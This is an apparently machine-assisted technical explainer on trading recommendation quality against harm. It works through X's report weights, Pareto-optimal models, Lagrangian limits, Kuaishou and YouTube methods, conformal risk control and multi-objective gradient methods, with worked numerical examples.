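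Large weights on rare events also magnify prediction errors. Suppose the true chance of a report on the example post is 1 in 10,000, but Phoenix predicts 1 in 1,000. The error is only 0.0009, but multiplied by 234 it lowers the post's score by 0.21, more than likes and replies together added to it in August. Such errors are hard to avoid because reports are rare. If a type of post is reported once in 1,560 viewings on average, 15,600 viewings would produce only about ten reports, and chance alone would typically move that count up or down by about three.

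A score below zero doesn't remove a post, because separate visibility rules determine whether X can show it at all. JOPR explains that X's code rescales negative totals into a narrow range just above zero, so those posts rank below all others but keep their order among themselves. This also prevents an error in the next steps, which multiply scores. Multiplying by 0.75, as X does for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, is supposed to lower a score but would raise −0.20 to −0.15.

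The more basic limitation is that the formula counts harm only as a complaint the viewer is likely to make. The person with an eating disorder who enjoys dieting videos has almost no chance of reporting one, and when the predicted chance is near zero, even a weight of a million would do little to the score. The positive terms have a similar problem, since an angry reply earns as many points as a friendly one. 404 Media, covering the study by Epstein and colleagues, described X as driving engagement by making users fight in the replies.

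X has begun to address a related problem, posts designed to draw engagement. According to Mick, an automated check now labels posts that push people to reply, and a labelled post gets no points for predicted replies. The example post's score would fall from 0.17 to 0.07, and a report risk of about 1 in 3,300 would then be enough to take it below zero. Removing a reward can therefore have the same effect as a much larger penalty. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

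Several of Slashdot's commenters pointed out that nobody outside the company can check whether X runs the code it released. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* explains that the weights in the 2023 code were adjustable settings with a default of zero, and that the values in the table came from a separate repository. The releases are good evidence of how X combines its predictions, but weaker evidence of the exact weights behind any particular person's feed.

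### What no weight can select

In the first section's table, each of the three Pareto-optimal models won at some weight, but that isn't guaranteed. Here are three new invented models, with quality and safety each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Model | Quality | Safety | Score with weight $w$ on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 − w |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 1 | w |

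All three systems are Pareto-optimal, since none is at least as good as another on both goals. B scores 0.45 at every weight $w$, while the system with no safety scores $1 - w$ and the one with no quality scores $w$. Those last two scores add up to 1, so the larger is always at least 0.5, and no weight selects B, the only system that offers some of each. As $w$ rises past 0.5, the choice jumps from the system with no safety to the one with no quality.

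On a graph of quality against safety, B lies just below the straight line joining A and C. A weighted sum can select only models on the outer edge of the set, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. If B scored 0.55 on both goals, it would lie above the line between A and C and would have the highest score for any weight between 0.45 and 0.55. A harm limit can also select models inside the outer edge. If a team requires safety of at least 0.4 and then picks the model with the highest quality, it gets the original B.

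The same arithmetic applies when a formula ranks individual posts. Suppose an engaging but harmful post has A's scores, a balanced one has B's, and a harmless but dull one has C's. The balanced post never ranks first. It ranks second when safety has a weight of 0.3, but last at any weight between 0.45 and 0.55. A team that weighted the two goals equally to promote balanced posts would therefore rank this one last.

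A defender of weighted sums can reply that B isn't worth having. If the operator assigns each user to A or C by a coin toss, average quality and average safety are both 0.5, better than B's 0.45 on each. B is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal once random assignment is allowed, and by these averages it is right that the weighted sum never selects it.

The reply assumes that averages are the right measure. The lottery leaves half the users with a safety of 0, whereas B gives everyone 0.45. An operator who cares about the worst-off user would therefore choose B. An operator who cares only about total damage might also choose B, if damage grows faster than exposure. For example, if exposure is 1 minus safety and damage is the square of exposure, each user suffers 0.55² ≈ 0.30 under B, compared with an average of 0.50 under the lottery, where half the users suffer 1 and half suffer 0.

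Tossing the coin again at each visit would spread the risk more evenly, because over many visits everyone would get each system about half the time. That would be reasonable for something like clickbait, where the harm comes from the total amount, but not for a person with a phobia or a history of suicidal thoughts, since one bad session may be enough to harm them.

### Tuning and diagnosing the weight

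Because the nominal weight is so uninformative, teams have to find a good value by experiment. The standard method is to sweep a range of weights, measure quality and harm at each, and plot one against the other. The first sweep should include zero and space the other weights by large multiples, because the useful range could be almost anywhere.

| Weight on harm | Quality (NDCG@10) | Harmful share of top ten | Top-ten lists that differ from weight 0 |
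|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 12% | – |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 12% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 9% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3% | 94% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 2% | 100% |

A weight of 0.1 has almost no effect. Raising the weight from 10 to 100 lowers quality by 0.23 to remove one percentage point of harm. The interesting trade-offs are between 1 and 10, so the team should run a second, finer sweep there. If the results still jump from one extreme to the other however small the steps, there may be systems like B in the gap that no weight can select.

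The harm on the graph should come from a separate measurement, such as human ratings, not from the formula's own predictions, because raising the weight on harm lowers predicted harm almost automatically. If the predictions are poor, the curve will look excellent while users see as much harmful material as before.

Trying different weights in a ranking formula takes little compute, because a team can store the predictions once and recalculate the order for each weight. If the weight is in the training loss, the team has to train a new model for each value, and preferably more than one, since two runs with identical settings can differ by chance. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker themselves, so researchers could in principle test different values of the report weight. But as one Slashdot commenter noted, the algorithm is of little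 use without the data.

The last column of the table guards against a harm term that is present in the formula but too weak to change any ranking. For two posts, the test is simple. If the more engaging post is also the more harmful, the penalty reverses their order only when

$$\lambda > \frac{\text{difference in engagement score}}{\text{difference in predicted harm}}.$$

Suppose one post scores 0.30 before penalties, with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a report, and another scores 0.20, with a 1 in 20,000 chance. Their engagement scores differ by 0.10 and their report risks by 0.00015, so the weight on report risk would have to exceed 667 to reverse their order. At X's weight of 234, the first post loses 0.047 and the second loses 0.012, so the order stays the same. Someone who saw only the size of the penalties would think the system was working. In some models of how recommendations change users,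 a harm penalty provably leaves the ranking unchanged.

A penalty in the training loss can fail in the same way. For a harmful item that every user clicks, the loss from the first section is $-\log f + \lambda f$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the score that minimizes this loss is $1/\lambda$, which is why $\lambda = 2$ gave 0.5. When $\lambda$ is 0.8, $1/\lambda$ is 1.25, but $f$ is a probability and can't exceed 1. The loss is therefore lowest at $f = 1$, the same score the item would get with no penalty.

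## Setting a limit on harm, during training or after it

A harm limit is easier to explain than a weight. "At most 1% of recommendations may be harmful" is a rule that a manager or regulator can discuss without knowing the units of the ranking formula. Written as a problem for training to solve, it is

$$\max_\theta \; Q(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\theta) \le b,$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the recommendations, $H$ is measured harm and $b$ is the limit. Engineers can build the limit into training, so that the model learns to recommend less harmful material, or they can leave the model alone and correct its output.

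### Letting training find the weight

The usual way to train under a limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a weighted sum but adjusts the weight automatically. With the preference loss standing in for quality (lower is better), the quantity to work with is

$$J(\theta, \lambda) = L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(H(\theta) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is now called a multiplier. Suppose that, for any given model, we choose the multiplier that makes $J$ as large as possible. If the model's harm is above the limit, the bracket is positive, and $J$ grows without bound as $\lambda$ grows. If harm is below the limit, the bracket is negative, so the best choice is $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the preference loss. The model with the lowest worst-case $J$ therefore has the lowest preference loss of all the models that meet the limit,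 so it solves the original problem.

In practice, training alternates between two steps. The first holds $\lambda$ fixed and improves the model. The second holds the model fixed and moves $\lambda$ in the direction that raises $J$. The slope of $J$ with respect to $\lambda$ is simply $H - b$, so the second step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(H - b)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. *LWGR* (2026), a method for adding world knowledge to generative recommenders, uses this rule, although its constraint stops the new model from falling behind a reference model and has nothing to do with harm.

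Here is the rule at work with a limit of 1% and a step size of 50, starting from $\lambda = 0$.

| Update | Measured harm | Excess over the limit | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.020 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.008 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.002 | +0.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The multiplier rises quickly while harm is far above the limit and stops rising once harm reaches it. If harm then dropped to 0.8%, the next update would lower $\lambda$ to 1.4, and training would give preference slightly more weight. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that when a language model was trained to be helpful within a limit on harmfulness, the multiplier rose while the model was over the limit and fell once it was under.

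The final value of the multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which relaxing the limit would lower the preference loss. At $\lambda = 1.5$, relaxing the limit from 1% to 1.1% would lower the loss by about 1.5 × 0.001 = 0.0015. A team can use that figure to decide whether the limit is worth the added preference loss. If the multiplier settles at zero, the limit adds no preference loss, because the model would have met it anyway.

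The share of harmful items in a recommender's top ten changes in jumps, when one item overtakes another, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. The model's update therefore needs a smooth substitute, such as the penalty $h f(x)$ from the first section, but the multiplier's update can use the real share. The measured share is also noisy. In a batch of 1,000 recommendations with a true harm rate of 1%, the number of harmful items typically varies by about three either way, which moves $\lambda$ by about 0.16 per update at a step size of 50. A smaller step or a larger batch reduces this noise.

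The method also shares a weakness of weighted sums. With a minimum safety of 0.4, it can't settle on the previous section's balanced model B. While $\lambda$ is below 1, A scores highest but has no safety, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, C scores highest. It is far safer than necessary but has no quality, so $\lambda$ falls again. Training keeps switching between A and C, using C about 40% of the time. The limit holds on average, but the model left when training stops will be either A or C.

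### When the multiplier never stops growing

Suppose that training can't reduce harm below 1.5%, which is over the limit. Once harm settles there, every update adds 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 to the multiplier, which reaches 250 after 1,000 updates and keeps growing. As it grows, preference counts for less and less, so the team gets a poor recommender that still exceeds the limit.

The warning sign for this is a multiplier that climbs while measured harm stays flat. A rising multiplier alone isn't enough to diagnose it, because the multiplier also rises when training is slow. It's sensible to cap the multiplier and have the software alert someone when the multiplier reaches the cap.

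The cause may be something that raising $\lambda$ further won't fix. The measurement may be wrong. If the judge made false alarms as often as Gemini did in Saffari and Pierri's test, measured harm would be about 13% even for a feed with no harmful videos, and training could not bring it down to 1%. The catalogue may also hold too few harmless items that suit a particular user. Or the smooth substitute may be falling while the real share stays the same, in which case the penalty needs redesigning.

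A limit can be too strict even when it is technically possible to meet. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that setting the limit at zero can badly damage performance. With a zero limit, a single mislabelled item can also keep the multiplier rising.

### Limits over a whole session

So far, each recommendation has counted separately, but what people watch now affects whether they stay and what they do next. Reinforcement learning accounts for these later effects by training a policy, a rule for choosing the next item, to maximise total reward over time. Adding a limit makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy must maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below $b$.

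Gu and colleagues list several ways to total up harm when setting a limit. For sessions of 200 videos, a limit on the mean might allow 1% harmful videos, or an average of two per session. A platform would meet it if nine sessions in ten had no harmful videos and the tenth had 20. A probabilistic limit, such as no more than two harmful videos in at least 95% of sessions, would rule that out. A discounted limit counts harm from each video slightly less than harm from the one before. With a discount factor of 0.95, harm 60 videos into a session counts only about 5% as much as harm at the start, so this is a poor choice for anyone worried about late-night binges. Limits can also apply to every step.

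The best-documented use of this approach in a large recommender comes from Kuaishou. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) set out to maximise watch time while keeping other responses, such as likes, shares and comments, above minimum levels. None of these limits is on harm itself, but the method is still relevant because it addresses the problem of rare signals, and harm labels are also rare.

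In an actor-critic system, the actor is the policy that chooses videos, and the critic predicts the total future reward. Every view produces some watch time, but in Kuaishou's public dataset, KuaiRand, only 1.6% of views led to a like, 0.24% to a comment and 0.048% to a "hate" reaction. A critic trained on the sum of these responses learns mostly about watch time, so Cai and colleagues train a separate critic for each response.

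They then train the policies in two stages. In the first, each auxiliary response gets its own policy, which tries to maximise that response and ignores watch time. In the second, the main policy maximises watch time while staying close to the auxiliary policies. With one auxiliary policy, the ideal main policy is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{aux}}(a)\, \exp\!\big(A(a)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{aux}}(a)$ is the auxiliary policy's probability of showing video $a$, and $A(a)$ is the extra watch time expected from showing it. Suppose the auxiliary policy would show video X 80% of the time and Y 20%, and Y has an advantage of 1 in watch time while X has 0. At $\lambda = 10$, the main policy shows Y 22% of the time, close to what the auxiliary policy would do. At $\lambda = 1$ the figure is 40%, and at $\lambda = 0.25$ it is 93%.

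Cai and colleagues tested the method offline on the 150 most viewed videos in KuaiRand. The table compares four methods with a model that imitates the logged recommendations.

| Method | Watch time | "Hate" reactions |
|---|---|---|
| One critic for a weighted sum of responses | +1.7% | +28.1% |
| The same, with separate critics | +1.1% | −8.5% |
| Two-stage method | +2.2% | −18.8% |
| Search for a Pareto-optimal policy | −7.4% | −57.0% |

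"Hate" is the closest thing here to a harm label, and the first row shows how a weighted sum can neglect a rare signal. Most of the improvement from the first row to the third came from separating the critics rather than from the two stages. Cai and colleagues count the method in the last row as a failure because it loses watch time, but an operator with a strict harm limit might prefer it. The estimates for "hate" are probably quite uncertain because they depend on so few events.

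In the live test, the two-stage method used one auxiliary policy trained on shares, downloads and comments together. Compared with Kuaishou's existing ranking model, it raised watch time by 0.38%, shares by 3.4% and downloads by 1.7%, but lowered comments by 0.6%. The single-critic method raised watch time by 0.31% and lowered comments by 1.3%. Kuaishou later deployed the two-stage method fully. The live test didn't measure harm, so it doesn't show whether "hate" reactions would fall as they did offline.

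The drop in comments is below the 1% that Cai and colleagues treat as significant, but it illustrates that their method limits losses only indirectly. Their formal problem sets a minimum for each response, but the algorithm never checks those minimums. It uses the same fixed $\lambda$ for every auxiliary policy and relies on the main policy staying close to them to keep the responses up. For harm, relying on closeness could needlessly lower the quality of recommendations. The policy that gets the fewest reports might show everyone weather forecasts, and the main policy would have to stay near it. A direct limit on reports would leave the main policy free to recommend anything that people don't report.

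Delayed harm causes a different problem. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a pattern it calls replay, in which a penalty suppresses harmful content for a while, the penalty fades, and the same content spreads again when similar circumstances return. It argues that Lagrangian methods don't prevent this. The update rule could allow replay in a system that keeps training after launch. If harm stays at 0.5% under a 1% limit, a multiplier of 1.5 falls to zero in six updates. When harmful content increases again, the multiplier has to climb back up while users are already seeing the material. Setting a minimum for the multiplier would help, but it would somewhat reduce quality when harm is low.

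### Adjusting the output to meet a limit

A team can also enforce a limit on top of a finished model by choosing ranking weights that satisfy it. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains how YouTube does this for several secondary goals. The paper addresses the problem that unrelated changes, such as a new model architecture, can push a secondary measure below its minimum, and engineers then have to retune the weights by hand.

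For a small fraction of requests, the system picks two candidate videos at random and shows them in prominent positions. This produces data that the ranking model hasn't skewed. For any proposed set of weights, the software works out which video in each pair would have ranked higher and averages the secondary measure over the higher-ranked videos. It then searches a grid for the smallest weights that meet every minimum. If the ranking already meets a minimum, the weight for that goal is zero, just as a Lagrange multiplier would be. The process repeats regularly, for example every day.

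Chang and colleagues tested automatic weights on a model they had deliberately altered to reduce one video property. The property fell by 2.25% with automatic weights, compared with 13.4% with a fixed weight. This is a large improvement, but the drop is still well above the 0.8% by which routine retraining moves the same measure. It probably remains because the offline estimate is good but imperfect; its correlation with the live result was 0.82 over 100 earlier experiments. A team with a firm limit should therefore set its target somewhat inside that limit.

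Weights can even change while the system is building a single list. Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, did this at Spotify to give a designated group of tracks a minimum share of listening. A generative model picks tracks one at a time, and a multiplier adds a bonus to designated tracks. Suppose a playlist of ten needs three of them, and the multiplier starts at 1 with a step size of 5. After a designated track, the multiplier drops to 0.03, so the next choice depends almost entirely on taste. Each ordinary track then multiplies it by about 4.5, to 0.14, 0.61 and 2.7, until the model picks another designated track. A harm limit would reverse the signs, so each harmful pick would make the next one less likely.

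In a live test with about a million users, this approach raised the designated tracks' share of listening by 5.4% without reducing minutes played, compared with 3.6% for a fixed weight. The experiment involved promoting content, so it supports the mechanism but not any particular claim about harm.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Unlike these methods, conformal risk control guarantees, under certain conditions, that the limit will hold for the next user. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). De Toni, Purificato and colleagues applied it in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) to unwanted recommendations, meaning items that a user flags with a button such as "do not recommend".

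The method works on any trained recommender. The team picks a limit $b$ on the expected share of unwanted items and sets aside data from $n$ users, which the recommender has not trained on. Each item has a score, and the system removes those below a threshold $t$. For each possible threshold, the team calculates the share of unwanted items in each user's list and averages over users to get $\hat R(t)$. It then deploys the lowest threshold that satisfies

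$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(t) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le b.$$

Here is an invented example with 999 users and a limit of 1%.

| Threshold | Average unwanted share | Left side of the formula | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.10% | 1.20% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.93% | 1.03% | No |
| 0.6 | 0.85% | 0.95% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.50% | 0.60% | Yes |

The team deploys a threshold of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 meets the limit on the raw average but fails once the formula adds a margin for the unknown next user. The margin is calculated as if this user had already arrived and their whole list were unwanted. If the average over all 1,000 people is within the limit even then, it is also within the limit for the user's real list. If the new user is no different in kind from the others, they are equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the expected unwanted share of their list is at most 1%.

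One of the guarantee's two main assumptions is exchangeability, which means that future users and items must resemble those in the held-out data. A new trend, a new model or a change in how people use the flag button can break this assumption, so the team has to recalculate the threshold regularly.

The second, that a stricter threshold never raises the unwanted share, is false. De Toni and colleagues argue that removing items can't raise the share, but the share is a fraction, and removing good items shrinks its denominator. In an example from their paper, four items have scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the unwanted one is the item with a score of 5. With no threshold, the unwanted share is 25%. A threshold of 2 removes the three good items and raises the share to 100%. Only a threshold above 5, which empties the list, brings it to zero.

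Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail by any amount when this assumption is false. Their repair replaces each user's share at a given threshold with the highest share at that threshold or any stricter one. In the four-item example, that would force the system to show nothing. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a more flexible guarantee, which is looser when adding or removing one person's data could change the chosen threshold a lot. Its most general version is too loose for a strict limit. With 11 candidate thresholds, the bound is 2.3 percentage points above the limit for 10,000 users and 0.25 points above it for a million.

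The guarantee also holds only on average and covers only what people flag. A 1% expected share could mean that 95% of users see nothing unwanted while 5% see lists that are 20% unwanted. De Toni and colleagues studied 7,601 Kuaishou users who had given negative feedback at least once in a month, and 96% of them had flagged fewer than 1 in 100 of the videos they saw. For most of these users, the recommender would meet a 1% limit without any change. A more meaningful limit of 0.05% would need data from at least 1,999 users, because the margin $1/(n+1)$ cannot exceed the limit.

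### Replacing items instead of removing them

A threshold strict enough to meet the limit may leave too few items to fill the screen. De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and not flagged. However, nearly 9% of the users had flagged a video on the second viewing that they had not flagged on the first. Many of them had barely watched it the first time, so the method reuses only videos that the user watched for more than a minimum share of their length.

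They tested both versions on KuaiRand data from 5,657 users and 117,695 videos, with lists of 20. Both kept the unwanted share at or below the target, and removal often pushed it lower than necessary. Removal sharply reduced NDCG as the target became stricter. Replacement preserved more of it, but recall fell with both versions because they drop new videos the user might have liked. When the researchers reused old videos without checking how long people had watched them, the unwanted share exceeded the target. Requiring any watch time above zero fixed this.

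A harm target of zero forced the system to remove or replace everything, which would fill the feed with videos from the user's own history, and new users have no history. Users who often report videos also had a disproportionate influence on the shared threshold, so those who rarely report anything lost more videos than necessary. Setting a separate limit for each group is one remedy.

Even a much simpler filter would help. Kuaishou showed about 8% of the users a video they had previously reported. Filtering against a list of reported videos would prevent this without any statistics.

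### Adjusting to a user's state of mind

RankAid, the re-ranking method that Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues designed for users with signs of suicidal thinking, uses a different kind of correction. Instead of enforcing a fixed limit, it gives each item a new score:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\; r - \alpha v \rho + \beta v \tau\big).$$

Here $r$ is the predicted relevance of the item, $v$ is the user's vulnerability, $\rho$ is the item's risk and $\tau$ is its therapeutic value, all between 0 and 1. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the system pushes risky items down and supportive ones up, and they have no effect for a user with $v = 0$.

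A language model rated the thriller *Copycat* at 0.70 for risk and 0.30 for therapeutic value, and *Toy Story* at 0.05 and 0.85. Suppose a user's predicted relevance is 0.80 for *Copycat* and 0.65 for *Toy Story*, and the weights on risk and therapeutic value are both 0.2, as in the main simulation. At full vulnerability ($v = 1$), *Copycat*'s score falls to 0.72 and *Toy Story*'s rises to 0.81. *Toy Story* ranks higher once $v$ passes 0.625.

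The simulation used the film ratings in MovieLens 1M. The language model, told to judge as a clinical psychologist would, labelled 18% of the films harmful, 34% neutral and 48% therapeutic. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues then raised $v$ from 0 to 1 and recorded what appeared in the top ten.

| Vulnerability | NDCG | Harmful films | Therapeutic films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 9.2% | 53.2% |
| 0.56 | 0.162 | 0.0% | 93.8% |
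| 1 | 0.150 | 0.0% | 97.0% |

The paper describes the loss of accuracy as slight, but NDCG fell by 26% at a vulnerability of 0.56 and by 32% at the maximum. That loss may well be worth accepting for someone in crisis. The further drop at the maximum is harder to justify, because there were no harmful films left to remove and the therapeutic share rose only from 94% to 97%.

The fall to zero could overstate the improvement, because the same language model produced both the risk scores used to push films down and the labels used to count the harmful films that remained. A harmful film that the model misjudged as safe would be neither pushed down nor counted. The simulation also can't show that the new list helps anyone, since it included no people in distress and didn't measure mood.

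Its biggest assumption is that the platform knows $v$. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag 90 people in crisis and 495 who are not. Most of the flagged users would get worse recommendations for no benefit, and the ten people in crisis whom the detector missed would get an ordinary feed. These errors might be acceptable for a correction as mild as swapping a thriller for a comedy, but they would be a stronger objection to a correction the user could notice and find insulting.

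### Whether to train or to filter

Corrections made after training are quick to change. When a dangerous challenge starts to spread, an engineer can block it within minutes, while retraining a large model may take days. They're also easier to audit, because a filter can log every item it removes and the rule that applied. A trained penalty is spread over millions of parameters, so auditors can check it only by looking at what the model recommends.

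That kind of check requires many labels when the limit is strict. If the true harm rate is 0.8% and the limit is 1%, it takes about 5,400 labelled recommendations to show with 95% confidence that the system complies. A filter's log proves that its rule ran, but finding the harmful items that the rule missed still requires the same sort of sample.

As the first section noted, the main weakness of filtering is that it can leave too few videos to recommend. If 290 of the 300 videos retrieved for someone with an eating disorder are about dieting, even a perfect filter leaves only ten, which may not fill one session. Moor and colleagues had a similar problem with shopping data when they tried to recommend more products, rather than fewer, from two categories that made up a small part of the catalogue. Re-ranking couldn't achieve a high share of these products because the model so rarely proposed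 any.

Training can change what the model proposes. The *OneRec Technical Report* gives an example from Kuaishou, where content farms produce large numbers of recycled clips. Without a filter, the new generative model showed more of these clips than the old system had. The engineers set a target for the clips' share and, whenever the share exceeded it, multiplied the clips' reward in training by a fixed factor below 1. Exposure to the clips fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. This reduction doesn't show whether the clips' share fell below the target. A fixed factor can't ensure that it does, but a penalty that kept rising until the target was met could.

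Training has side effects that a filter doesn't. A model trained to avoid dieting videos may also avoid harmless cooking videos that resemble them, and those videos won't appear in a log of removed items. Correcting the mistake requires retraining the model.

For serious harms, it makes sense to train the model so that most of what it proposes is acceptable, then filter its proposals with a threshold set on held-out data. Retraining changes the scores, so the old threshold's guarantee doesn't apply to the new model, and the team has to recalculate the threshold before each new model goes live.

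## Mapping the possible trade-offs and choosing one to deploy

Before choosing a harm limit, people usually want to know how much quality they would lose at each possible limit. They need a map of the available trade-offs, called the Pareto front, so they can pick one point on it to deploy, called the operating point. Sweeping a weight produces a rough map, but if the weight is in the training loss, every point requires training a new model. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need no preset weight, and for ways to get the whole map from a single model.

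### Improving two goals with every step

Training software improves a model using a gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases. It moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, then recalculates the gradient. Each goal has its own gradient, and a step that helps one goal may hurt another. With two goals, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm looks for a step that helps both. *Multi-Gradient Descent for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Milojković, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) adapted the algorithm to film and book recommendations, pairing accuracy with goals such as revenue.

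At each step, the algorithm considers every weighted average of the two gradients, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and takes the shortest:

$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \; \|\alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}.$$

If the formula gives a weight $\alpha$ outside the range from 0 to 1, the algorithm uses the nearer end of the range.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the preference loss has the gradient $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and the harm loss has the gradient $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. A step based on $g_1$ alone would lower the preference loss but raise the harm loss, because the inner product of the two gradients is negative (−0.5). The formula gives $\alpha$ = 1.75/3.25 = 0.54, and the shortest average is

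$$0.54 \times (1, 0) + 0.46 \times (-0.5, 1) = (0.31, 0.46).$$

The inner product of this vector with either gradient is 0.31, so a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. The rates match because the vector is the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. If one loss fell faster, moving some weight to the other loss's gradient would give a shorter average.

Equal improvement depends on the units. If the team multiplies the harm loss by 10, its gradient becomes (−5, 10) and the weight on the preference gradient rises to 0.96. Both losses still fall at the same rate in the new units, so harm in the old units falls only a tenth as fast as the preference loss. Mitrevski, Filipovic and colleagues (2020), in *Momentum-based Gradient Methods in Multi-Objective Recommendation*, write that the algorithm favours goals with a larger scale, but in this example it does the opposite.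 Either way, both papers sensibly divide each gradient by the value of its loss at the start of training, so that the units no longer matter.

Rare harms cause a worse problem because training usually calculates gradients on small batches of records, which may contain no harmful ones. If 1 record in 1,000 is harmful, about 37% of batches of 1,000 records contain none. On those batches, a penalty that applies only to harmful items has a gradient of zero. The shortest average of the gradients is then also zero, so the model doesn't update, even to improve on preference. Mitrevski and colleagues keep a running average of each goal's gradient and use it to correct the gradients before combining them. They did this to reduce noise in general, but it should also help here because the running average includes gradients from earlier batches that did contain harmful records.

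### Where the algorithm stops

The algorithm stops when the shortest average is zero, which happens when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. A model at such a point is Pareto-stationary, meaning no small change improves both goals to first order. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but the converse isn't always true, because the test covers only small changes. Suppose training stops at a model with a preference loss of 0.35 and 5% harmful recommendations. A very different set of parameters might give a loss of 0.30 and 3% harm, but the algorithm won't reach it if every path there first makes one of the goals worse.

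Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Unidirectional Pareto Optimality for Multi-Task Learning with Constraints*, tested several gradient-based methods on three artificial problems with known answers. The problems were non-convex, meaning roughly that their losses or constraints had bumps and hollows that could mislead a search. The methods had mixed accuracy on one problem and failed on the other two. Gupta and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their problems had at most 30 variables, but large neural networks also have non-convex losses.

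Even when the algorithm reaches the Pareto front, the operator doesn't control where on the front it stops. For example, a model might have a single parameter $x$, a preference loss of $x^2$ and a harm loss of $(x-1)^2$. Every value of $x$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal. If training starts at $x = 3$, both losses fall until $x$ reaches 1, where the harm loss is zero and the algorithm stops. If training starts at $x = -2$, it stops at 0, where the preference loss is zero and the harm loss is 1. If it starts at 0.4, $x$ never changes. The starting parameters of a real model are largely random, so the trade-off depends partly on luck. Huang and colleagues write that the way to get a different solution from this algorithm is to change the random seed.

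### Holding one goal at a set level

Huang and colleagues wanted more control. Their framework MoRec, which the first section introduced for its sampling weights, also has a feedback controller that works like a thermostat. The operator sets a target for the accuracy loss, and the controller keeps adjusting the weight on accuracy:

$$\alpha_{\text{acc}} = \frac{K_p}{1 + e^{\,\text{err}_t}} - K_i \sum_{j=1}^{t} \text{err}_j + \alpha_{\min}, \qquad \text{err}_t = \text{target loss} - \text{current loss}.$$

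Suppose the target is 0.20 and the current loss is 0.25, so the error is −0.05. With the published settings, $K_p = 0.01$ and $K_i = 0.001$, the fraction rises only from 0.0050 to 0.0051. But if the loss stays at 0.25 for 1,000 batches, the errors add up to −50, which raises the weight by 0.05. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from the accumulated error. A Lagrange multiplier grows in much the same way. MoRec sets its target for accuracy, and the other goals improve only as far as that target allows. An operator whose priority is reducing harm could give the controller a harm target instead.

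Huang and colleagues tested MoRec with two base models on each of three datasets, two from Amazon and one from Xbox. The goals were accuracy, revenue, fairness between item categories, and a match between the popularity of recommended items and those in the training data. They counted a solution as valid if it kept at least 97% of the base model's accuracy. Each method produced at least six solutions per test. The table shows the best valid solution or, if none was valid, the most accurate one.

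| Method | Tests with a valid solution | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 3 of 6 | 47% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 1 of 6 | 29% |
| The same, steered by preference weights (PEMTL) | 5 of 6 | 13% |
| A stricter version of PEMTL (EPO) | 1 of 6 | 19% |
| MoRec | 6 of 6 | 3% |

The comparison probably understates how well fixed weights can perform. Putting almost all the weight on accuracy would probably have met the 97% floor, so the three failures suggest that the sweep was too narrow. For MoRec, Huang and colleagues first tried coordinating the goals with preference weights and bounds, found no advantage over a plain weighted sum, and kept the weighted sum with the controller on top. They also had to set a separate target loss for each combination of dataset and base model, which takes some trial and error.

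In one test, MoRec raised accuracy by 28% and PEMTL raised it by 36%. Neither method is designed to improve accuracy, so the base model may not have been fully trained, and some of the reported improvement could come from extra training.

### One model for every trade-off

An operator who doesn't yet know which trade-off to choose would like to try several without training a model for each. Wilm, Normann and Stepprath built a model for this at the German online shop OTTO (*Pareto Front Approximation for Multi-Objective Session-Based Recommender Systems*, 2024). It predicts a visitor's next action from the products they have clicked during the current visit. Its two training objectives are to predict clicks, which bring in money from sponsored products, and to predict orders.

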